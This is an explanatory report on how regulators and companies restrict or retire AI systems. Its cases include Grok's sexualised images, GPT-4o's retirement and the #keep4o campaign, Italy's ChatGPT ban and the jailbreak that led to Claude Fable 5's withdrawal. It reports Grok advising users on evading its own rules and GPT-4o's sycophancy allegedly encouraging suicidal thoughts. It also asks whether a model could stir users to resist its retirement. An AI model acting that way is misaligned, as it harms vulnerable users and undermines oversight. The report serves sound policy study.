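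Vergnolle studied the three annual risk reports X had produced by late 2026. None assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it, and that the Commission should say so plainly. X may well contest this, but if X could exclude Grok, platforms could leave their riskiest features out of their own risk assessments.

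By early December the Commission had not reached a decision. It has rarely fined companies under this law. Only three had been fined by then, according to *Soziale Medien*, a German news report from inSüdthüringen. One was X, which was fined €120 million in December 2025 for matters unrelated to Grok's images. The Commission tells critics of its pace that its decisions have to survive in court.

In the same week, an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the existing ones. But the ban has the advantage of applying to the AI tool itself, while the Digital Services Act reached Grok mainly through its connection to a large platform.

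### Lawsuits in the United States

American authorities have mostly relied on consumer protection law. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026. By then SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. The states allege that the company deliberately chose weak safeguards to attract users and misled the public about what Grok would block.

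Virginia alleges in its complaint that subscribers could still make the images after the first January restriction, which let the company profit from them, and that anyone could evade the second by using the separate app and website. The state's investigators also reported that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes gave users advice on getting around them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. Both states want court orders to end the practices. The company says it acted promptly once it learned of the misuse, and X's safety team says it keeps adjusting its protections as abusers change tactics.

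Sixteen other plaintiffs, including the city of Baltimore, had already sued, and California's attorney general had opened an investigation. Clubic reports that before its stock market listing, SpaceX estimated the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million. That sum is large enough to give the company a financial reason to fix the chatbot, which fines under the Digital Services Act had not yet done.

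In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, its first such case against a user (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In August, the Justice Department argued that only the users were to blame, according to The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn*. Users who make such images are to blame, but they can't install the safeguards that made three rival chatbots refuse the same requests. If the courts excuse the developer, it will have less reason to act quickly to withdraw a function that people abuse.

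## Retiring a model its users want to keep: GPT-4o after GPT-5

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, and thousands of people asked for it back. Within about a day, the company restored the model for paying customers, who kept it for another six months. OpenAI then removed it again, despite an even bigger protest.

### Removal and return in August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Wu (2026) calculated in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had by then been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

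Willison noted that consumer accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5, and that existing GPT-4o chats would open in the new model. OpenAI also replaced the menu of models with an "autoswitcher", software that chose a version of GPT-5 for each question.

Users immediately complained about the lack of warning and GPT-5's tone, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). Around noon Pacific time the next day, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the paid Plus plan, and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it in their menu again, and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get it back, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o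 and boosts GPT-5 limits*.

OpenAI could reverse the withdrawal this quickly because it was still running GPT-4o for API customers. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said that the autoswitcher had broken for part of launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some early complaints were therefore about a temporary bug, but people kept asking for GPT-4o long after OpenAI had fixed the bug.

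### A tool, a companion and a choice

Users posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read every post and categorised the complaints. About 13% of the posts described GPT-4o as a tool the writer depended on, 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, and around 6% did both.

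The first group had built their work around GPT-4o. They had learned which prompts it handled well and what its answers would look like, and some of that knowledge was useless with GPT-5. One user called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and described losing it without notice as a huge blow. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* also reports broken workflows. For these users, a longer transition or a good enough replacement could have solved most of the problem.

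Users who had lost a companion found little comfort in a better model. Some had named their chatbot and thought of it as a particular individual. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others complained that GPT-5 could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Several said they were grieving, and one regretted not getting to say goodbye.

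Other users objected to having no say. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right. Lai used lists of words and phrases to classify posts, and found that 27.7% of those mentioning a loss of choice also used the language of rights and consent, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Posts mentioning a loss of choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% used rights language.

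Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private disappointment into a collective protest. This is plausible, but the percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 31 posts are a tiny group, and people who complain about losing a choice are likely to mention their right to choose. The whole sample came from only 381 accounts, all using the campaign's hashtag, so it can't show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT users.

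In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied a broader group by analysing 137,154 posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. Overall, the posts showed ChatGPT becoming an everyday product, but those about emotional attachment to it or using it for mental health support rose steadily from soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Attachment was therefore a growing subject outside the campaign too, although people who post on Reddit are not typical of all ChatGPT users.

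Dai and colleagues also designed a monitoring method that could have detected the increase by October 2024, ten months before the removal. OpenAI could have used such a warning to plan a gentler withdrawal.

### What happened to Replika's users in 2023

OpenAI also had a precedent in Replika, an app whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. Roughly half of its users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play worldwide. Chatbots that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". Luka gave no warning, and users described their companions as "lobotomized", according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). On 24 March, about seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

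De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. The average number of negative posts a day rose from about 23 before the update to 141 after it. The total number of posts containing terms linked to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. The forums had also become busier, but the share of posts containing these terms still rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%.

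These numbers show real distress, though the Reddit data can't show how many users became ill or whether those who posted were already struggling. Forum moderators took the risk seriously enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update and rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn their original companion. The average was about 8 if the companion stayed the same and 51 if it became cold and rejected them. When the company offered a way back to the old version, the average for the cold companion fell to 39. But the offer raised the average for an unchanged companion to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

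Being able to return to the old version therefore helped, but did not remove the grief. It may also have a drawback that a short survey about an imaginary update can't measure. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, summarises MIT Media Lab research on five online communities. When people believed the loss was reversible, some became stuck trying to restore the old personality.

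De Freitas and colleagues later studied Replika and the GPT-5 launch together, using 54,861 posts and seven surveys. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports that negative posts, talk of loss and the wish to have the old version back all increased after the updates. ChatGPT, unlike Replika, had not been sold as a companion, but some of its users reacted in much the same way.

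### The second removal

GPT-4o returned with a restriction. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. These were the conversations that many of the campaigners valued most.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave individual users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

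That 0.1% share would be half a million people out of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April 2025. The percentage is also low partly because free users could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had a choice.

The campaign resumed, and posts peaked around the retirement date. During a live podcast on 6 February, a host told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman did not discuss the retirement but said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and were something to worry about more. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule.

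The withdrawal reached different customers at different times:

| Date (2026) | Who or what lost access |
|---|---|
| 13 February | Individual ChatGPT users |
| 17 February | API customers using "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version that followed the one in ChatGPT |
| 3 April | Businesses and schools using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT |

Organisations therefore had about nine weeks to adapt their custom chatbots, according to OpenAI's help page, while individuals had about two. After April, the API still offered a fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Developers could build a chatbot on it, but it was older than the version most campaigners had been talking to. Writing in August 2026, Wu found no fixed copy of that later version on offer.

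### What the campaign asked for

Wu's study covers both removals. It includes 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 22,900 of the posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing a change to it. Each post could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
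| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Of the posts that cited personalised help, which includes help with work and study, 63% also cited trust or a relationship. GPT-4o was evidently both a tool and a companion for many people, and someone who had written a novel with it might have lost both.

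Campaigners asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, slightly more than the 42% in which they asked for GPT-4o to stay or return. They asked for compensation or similar redress in just 1%.

These results are provisional. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-4o. The checks on its accuracy were unfinished, and those on the demands had not started. For the reasons, a human researcher's labels on a sample of 200 posts matched the majority label from five models moderately well. The average account contributed almost ten posts, so the most active campaigners had a large influence on the percentages.

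### Arguments for and against the retirement

The safety argument for retiring GPT-4o is that the warmth users wanted to keep came with sycophancy, which had led OpenAI to roll back the model's April 2025 update. A model that readily agrees with people can harm those who are deluded or suicidal. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement of GPT-5 over GPT-4o. By this argument, users' intense attachment to GPT-4o is a reason to retire it. Altman said the attachment made him uneasy.

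Lawsuits gave OpenAI a strong reason to stop offering GPT-4o. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company over his conversations with the model. Their complaint alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had rushed its release. Seven more suits, filed in November, alleged that OpenAI had released the model despite warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

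A simpler argument for retiring a model is that it saves money. OpenAI has to keep separate machines loaded with each model's weights, and some will sit idle if few people choose that model. Engineers must also maintain and test every model on offer. In its January announcement, OpenAI said that retiring models let it focus on the ones most people used.

OpenAI did not give safety or the lawsuits as reasons in its announcement. It sold access to GPT-4o for six months and then left an older version in the API, which would be hard to explain if it had considered the model too dangerous to offer. The company may have judged the risk tolerable with the September restriction in place, or it may have avoided saying anything that could help the plaintiffs.

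Users had a strong case against how OpenAI retired GPT-4o. OpenAI had promised plenty of notice but gave two weeks, which is not much time to rebuild a year of work. It had also called the replacements adequate based on its own improvements, but the people who depended on GPT-4o disagreed. Most of these people had done nothing wrong, and the model's effect on some vulnerable users did not prove it was bad for everyone.

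They could also argue that removing a model itself causes harm, and the Replika studies support this. Companionship and emotional matters made up only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in a usage study that Dai and colleagues cite, but removal could still seriously affect the people who sent them.

The two sides disagree most about what attachment means. A user who says that GPT-4o relieved his depression may be right, and so may a psychiatrist who worries about what happens when that user has no other support. In either case, removing the model suddenly is risky. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. These would make a planned retirement easier for users, though a company could not keep offering a model that it had to shut down immediately because it was dangerous.

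### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and to preserve a report with the weights.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic wrote in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that keeping old models public was too costly and complex, but that retiring them meant users lost models they valued and researchers could no longer study them. The company also mentioned possible risks to safety and to the models' welfare, though whether models have any welfare is unsettled.

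Storing a model's weights is cheap compared with running the model for the public. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights doesn't oblige it to give anyone access, although the company says in *Model deprecations* that it hopes to make past models available to the public again at some point. The commitment also doesn't specify what would happen to the weights if Anthropic closed or was bought by another company.

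Preserving a retired model's weights lets its developer reverse a mistaken retirement, as OpenAI did when it quickly restored GPT-4o. But someone could also steal the preserved model or restart it by mistake, as Microsoft did with Tay. This risk is acceptable for a harmless old chatbot, but a developer that retired a model because it was dangerous would have to guard the weights for as long as it kept them.

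### Whether GPT-4o had any part in its rescue

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The effect is real, but it doesn't require the model to want anything. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on what users liked. Some users came to love the model and defended it when the company took it away, as people have done for television series.

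There is no sign that GPT-4o sought to stay in service. Lai and Wu studied public posts, so they could not have seen whether the model urged users in private chats to campaign for it. But the known events can be explained without that, and OpenAI controlled the model throughout. It removed GPT-4o in August, chose to bring it back, and removed it for individual users on the planned date in February.

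Pressure from users led OpenAI to reverse its first withdrawal of GPT-4o for about six months, from 8 August to 13 February. In terms of the switch-off objection, OpenAI was able to turn the model off every time, but it changed its mind about doing so. During those months, paying customers could still choose a model that OpenAI itself considered worse than its successor on emotional reliance. By February, OpenAI had a replacement that most people accepted, and GPT-4o's remaining supporters could not stop the retirement. A company would find it much harder to withdraw a model that most of its customers still used and for which it had no replacement.

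## Suspensions ordered by data protection authorities

OpenAI chose when to withdraw GPT-4o, but a data protection authority can force a company to suspend a system. These authorities enforce privacy law, so they can't ban a model merely because it is dangerous. They can, however, forbid a company from handling its users' information, which a chatbot must do to answer them. Italy's authority did so in March 2023, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there the next day.

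### How an authority stops a service

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a national authority can temporarily or permanently limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. Processing covers almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, including collecting and storing it. When someone in Rome uses ChatGPT, OpenAI processes their account details and anything personal in their messages. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of Italy's ban that OpenAI could not serve Italians without processing their data, so the order required it to stop serving them.

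The company has to carry out the order itself, because the authority has no way to turn off its computers. If the company refuses, the authority can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The threat works well on a company that wants to do business in Europe, and less well on one with no staff or money there.

Governments can also restrict a service through other companies. Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores in one country, which prevents new downloads but usually leaves the app working on phones that already have it. Internet providers can block a service without the developer's help, but users can evade the block with a VPN, as they could when three Asian countries blocked Grok. A developer that obeys an order can block users more thoroughly, because it can check their accounts and payment details as well as their apparent location.

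Data protection authorities normally investigate before they order anything. In urgent cases, the president of the Garante, Italy's authority, can issue an order alone. The order lapses unless the four-member board confirms it within a month, according to Il Foglio (2023).

A company with an EU office is further protected because the authority in the country of its main EU office leads any cross-border case, and other authorities can usually step in only with urgent measures lasting up to three months. OpenAI had no recognised EU office in March 2023, so Italy's Garante could act on its own.

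### From a bug to a ban in ten days

On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI confirmed that users might also have seen names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante learned of the leak from the press and opened an inquiry.

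Apart from the leak, the Garante suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and had not properly told people about it, including those who had never used ChatGPT. It also objected that ChatGPT made false statements about real people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages even though the service was meant for people over 13.

The Garante's president signed the order on Thursday 30 March. It took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal database of the European Audiovisual Observatory. ChatGPT stayed available in Italy for several hours after the Garante announced the ban on Friday (casilli.fr, *ChatGPT banned over data privacy*), until Sam Altman said that evening that OpenAI was withdrawing it. Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to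 the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023).

The Garante took ten days from the leak to detect the problem and decide on the ban, which then took about a day to carry out. But the more serious complaint was about training, which OpenAI had done before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Measured from the training, the ban came at least four months late, and it might have come even later if the bug had not drawn the Garante's attention.

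The withdrawal was also incomplete. In *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported that the API and Microsoft's Bing chatbot still worked. Bing's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, so people in Italy could keep using much the same technology through Microsoft. One user reached ChatGPT through a VPN set to Los Angeles. Another, an Italian living abroad, lost his subscription and thought it was because he had paid with an Italian card. According to Business Standard, OpenAI paused renewals and refunded Italians who had bought a subscription in March.

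### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and its executives spoke to the board by video two days later. The board confirmed the ban on 8 April. On 11 April it set nine conditions (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023) and promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. The table groups the conditions by subject.

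| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to everyone, including people who don't use ChatGPT, how it trains models on personal data | Published a privacy policy and help pages, with links at login and registration |
| Let people object to this use of their data | Added forms for objecting and for requesting deletion |
| Let people correct false information about themselves or, if that is technically impossible, have it deleted | Accepted requests, but was still researching how to make corrections |
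| Stop relying on the contract with users as the legal basis for training | Relied on "legitimate interest" instead |
| Ask users their age | Refused accounts to children under 13 and asked older minors to confirm a parent's consent |
| Submit a plan for real age checks by 31 May and start them by 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, to do the checks on 29 September |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed in advance | Placed an interview and advertisements in newspapers without agreeing them first |

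On 28 April, OpenAI told the Garante that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again the same day, Fortune (2023) reported. The ban had lasted four weeks.

The Garante's conditions required OpenAI to change its notices, forms and sign-up process, but not to retrain a model or remove anything from its weights, even though the Garante suspected that the company had trained its models unlawfully. OpenAI changed its legal justification for the training to "legitimate interest", which did not alter the trained models. Under the GDPR, this ground lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

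Correction was harder because a language model has no separate, editable entry for each person. The Garante had anticipated this problem and allowed deletion as an alternative, but deleting a name from the training data doesn't remove what an existing model has learned. OpenAI could at most filter the answers or leave the data out of its next model.

The Garante had little leverage over the last two conditions because ChatGPT was already back. The regulator could have reimposed the ban but never did. On 18 May it complained that OpenAI had run its newspaper campaign without consulting it, and the two were still arguing about the campaign in June.

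### How the ban affected programmers

The ban gave economists a rare chance to see what happens when people suddenly lose an AI tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky, of Monash University in Australia, studied programmers on GitHub, where public projects keep a dated record of every change. They compared the change in output in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days. This comparison removes effects shared by all the countries, such as a slowdown before Easter, so any remaining difference should be due to the ban.

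Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data on about 8,200 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France to study Italy's ChatGPT ban. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of releasing a finished version of some software fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. However, only about 2.4% of these users made a release on a given day, and the estimate's margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%. Other measures of output showed no clear change.

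A year later, the economists replaced that paper with a larger study of more than 36,000 people that added Spain to the comparison. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the four working days before the ban with the first four during it. Italian programmers' overall output did not change significantly, although they closed fewer reported bugs and other issues.

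Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days, they were about 10% more likely than expected to produce something, and projects accepted more of the changes they proposed. The paper suggests that ChatGPT's wrong answers slow beginners down because they can't easily spot the mistakes, but gives simple distraction as another possible explanation.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italians' coding output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. Beginners' output benefited most from ChatGPT.

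The longer study is the better guide to the loss from a month's withdrawal, since Kreitmeir and Raschky saw only the first few days, when people were still adjusting. Even 6.4% is modest, but programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. A ban on every such tool would probably have caused a larger loss.

Some people also got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs were 52 percentage points above that estimate on Google's relative scale, and they averaged about 21 points above it over the working week. Because people who search for a VPN don't necessarily use one, the researchers also looked at Tor, a free network that hides where a user is connecting from. That week,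 the number of Italians using Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, was about 9% higher than expected, while the number using its ordinary ones barely changed.

These figures cover everyone in Italy, not just ChatGPT users, so we can't use them to work out what share of users evaded the ban. They do show that people started looking for a way around it on the first working day. Some programmers must have kept using ChatGPT throughout, so both studies may understate the effect of losing it completely. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it was unlikely to have changed their results much.

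### The fine and the court ruling

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to it, had not identified a legal basis before training its models, had not informed people properly and had not checked ages. It also penalised the company over the disputed campaign of May 2023.

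OpenAI never had to pay the fine. A court in Rome suspended it in March 2025, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), depended on which country's authority was entitled to decide the case. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The judge ruled that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the judge found no basis for this in the GDPR.

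The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten arguments and did not examine the other nine, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) overstates the ruling by describing it as overturning the substance of the decision.

The ruling did not overturn the emergency ban of 2023, but it makes a similar ban harder to impose. Ireland's data protection authority now leads cross-border cases about OpenAI, so the Garante would have to show an urgent need to protect people's rights before it could suspend ChatGPT in Italy, even temporarily. This is reasonable protection for companies against 27 conflicting decisions, but the authority most worried about a chatbot may lack the power to suspend it.

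### Orders against Replika and Meta

The Garante issued a similar order against Replika in early February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and the lack of any real age check. The order covered only people in Italy, but the app's maker, Luka, then removed erotic role-play worldwide. A company can find it simpler to change a product for everyone than to keep a separate version for one country, so a national order can affect users in other countries. The Garante later suspended the order on conditions. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks were still inadequate.

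On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day, then about US$9,000. In response, Meta also suspended some generative AI tools in Brazil, which the order had not required. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta promised to notify users, make it easier for them to object and leave out data from people under 18.

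An order of this kind can work well if it comes before training, because data that wasn't used to train a model can't affect its weights. The order doesn't change models the company has already trained.

### DeepSeek's app and its weights

DeepSeek was harder to act against than OpenAI. The Chinese company's chatbot gained millions of downloads within days in January 2025 (Garante Privacy, 2026). The Garante asked the two companies behind it what data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

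The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before. People who had installed it could reportedly keep using it, and some could still reach the website. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT in Italy within a day because it accepted the Garante's authority, at least for the moment. A company that denies being subject to the law lacks that reason to cooperate, so the authority has to ask app stores and internet providers for help.

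South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission asked DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app. DeepSeek agreed to do so from 15 February and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law. Existing users could still use the app, and the website stayed open to everyone. The commission could only advise people not to enter personal information. It later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including their chatbot prompts. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

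Neither country's measure covered copies of the model run by others, because an order addressed to DeepSeek doesn't bind them. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. Other companies soon offered R1 on their own servers, and people could run smaller versions on a laptop.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, was worried about Italians' data reaching DeepSeek's servers in China. People who run the model on their own computers send no data there, so independent copies arguably solved the privacy problem for those who used them. But the suspensions would have done very little against a dangerous capability, as with the closing of Galactica's demo, because people could still run their own copies.

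### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has gone further than the European authorities and ordered companies to destroy models. It reasons that companies should not keep benefiting from data they obtained by deception. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos without properly asking them. In 2022 it reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data through a weight-loss app without their parents' consent.

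Deleting a model prevents a company from quietly restarting it later. But an order binds only the companies it names, and a regulator largely has to trust them to find and delete every copy. The systems in these two cases were also small and specialised. Deleting a leading language model would destroy something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and that many other businesses depend on, so a regulator would face enormous pressure to accept a milder remedy. EU authorities may also have the power to order deletion. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates them, said in December 2024 that they could do so for an unlawfully trained model if lesser measures were not enough.

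The FTC brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used the technology in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

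In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security and to delete the images it had collected and any models it had built from them. It had stopped using the system more than three years earlier. The ban could prevent Rite Aid from starting again, but it came too late to protect the customers whom staff had wrongly accused.

### The European Commission's new powers

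Privacy law is poorly suited to dealing with a dangerous model, because an authority has to find a fault in how personal data is handled. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more direct power over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about these models, evaluate them and require changes. It can also require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, where it considers this necessary and appropriate. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

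The law calls such a demand a request, and the Commission may first hold talks in which the company can offer commitments instead. Talks are a sensible way to settle a dispute about paperwork, but they could take too long if a model were already doing serious harm. The Commission also depends on the company, as the Garante did, to act.

The Commission does not appear to have used these powers to restrict any model. The US government, by contrast, used an export control order to take Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, two months before the Commission's powers began.

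## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order under export law against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of their capabilities rather than their handling of personal data. Anthropic turned off both models for all customers worldwide less than five hours after receiving the order. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with an extra safeguard.

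### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic is an interested party, so its account needs checking against others where possible.

Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted organisations that look for flaws in their own software before attackers find them. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with hacking and answers that appear to give it.

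A jailbreak is a way to get past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of behaviours. Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably couldn't make Fable 5 immune to jailbreaks. It aimed to ensure that any jailbreaks were either narrow or took extensive resources to find.

### Three days from release to cut-off

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak within two days of the release and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to him the same day.

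At 1 PM Eastern time on Friday, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic left them online. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a written order, which reached the company at 5:21 PM, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

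The most precise record of the cut-off is a log published by a customer, Willison (2026), from a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting through the API about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9:58 PM. The next attempt, at 9:59 PM, returned an error message recommending Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This was about 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. The log covers only one user, and others may have lost access earlier or later, but Axios also reported that users lost Fable 5 by about 10 PM.

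Anthropic probably spent part of that evening working out what the order meant. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick back after realising the company would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The government learned of the jailbreak two days after the release and took about a day to order the withdrawal, which Anthropic carried out the same evening. The withdrawal was quicker than OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o because Anthropic only had to refuse requests for Fable 5, not load another model in its place. The argument beforehand took longer. Anthropic knew about the jailbreak and had decided that it did not justify a withdrawal, so Fable 5 would have stayed online without the order.

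### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans too

Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes Lutnick's demand that Anthropic get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. In this area of law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown, and in theory Americans could have kept using both models.

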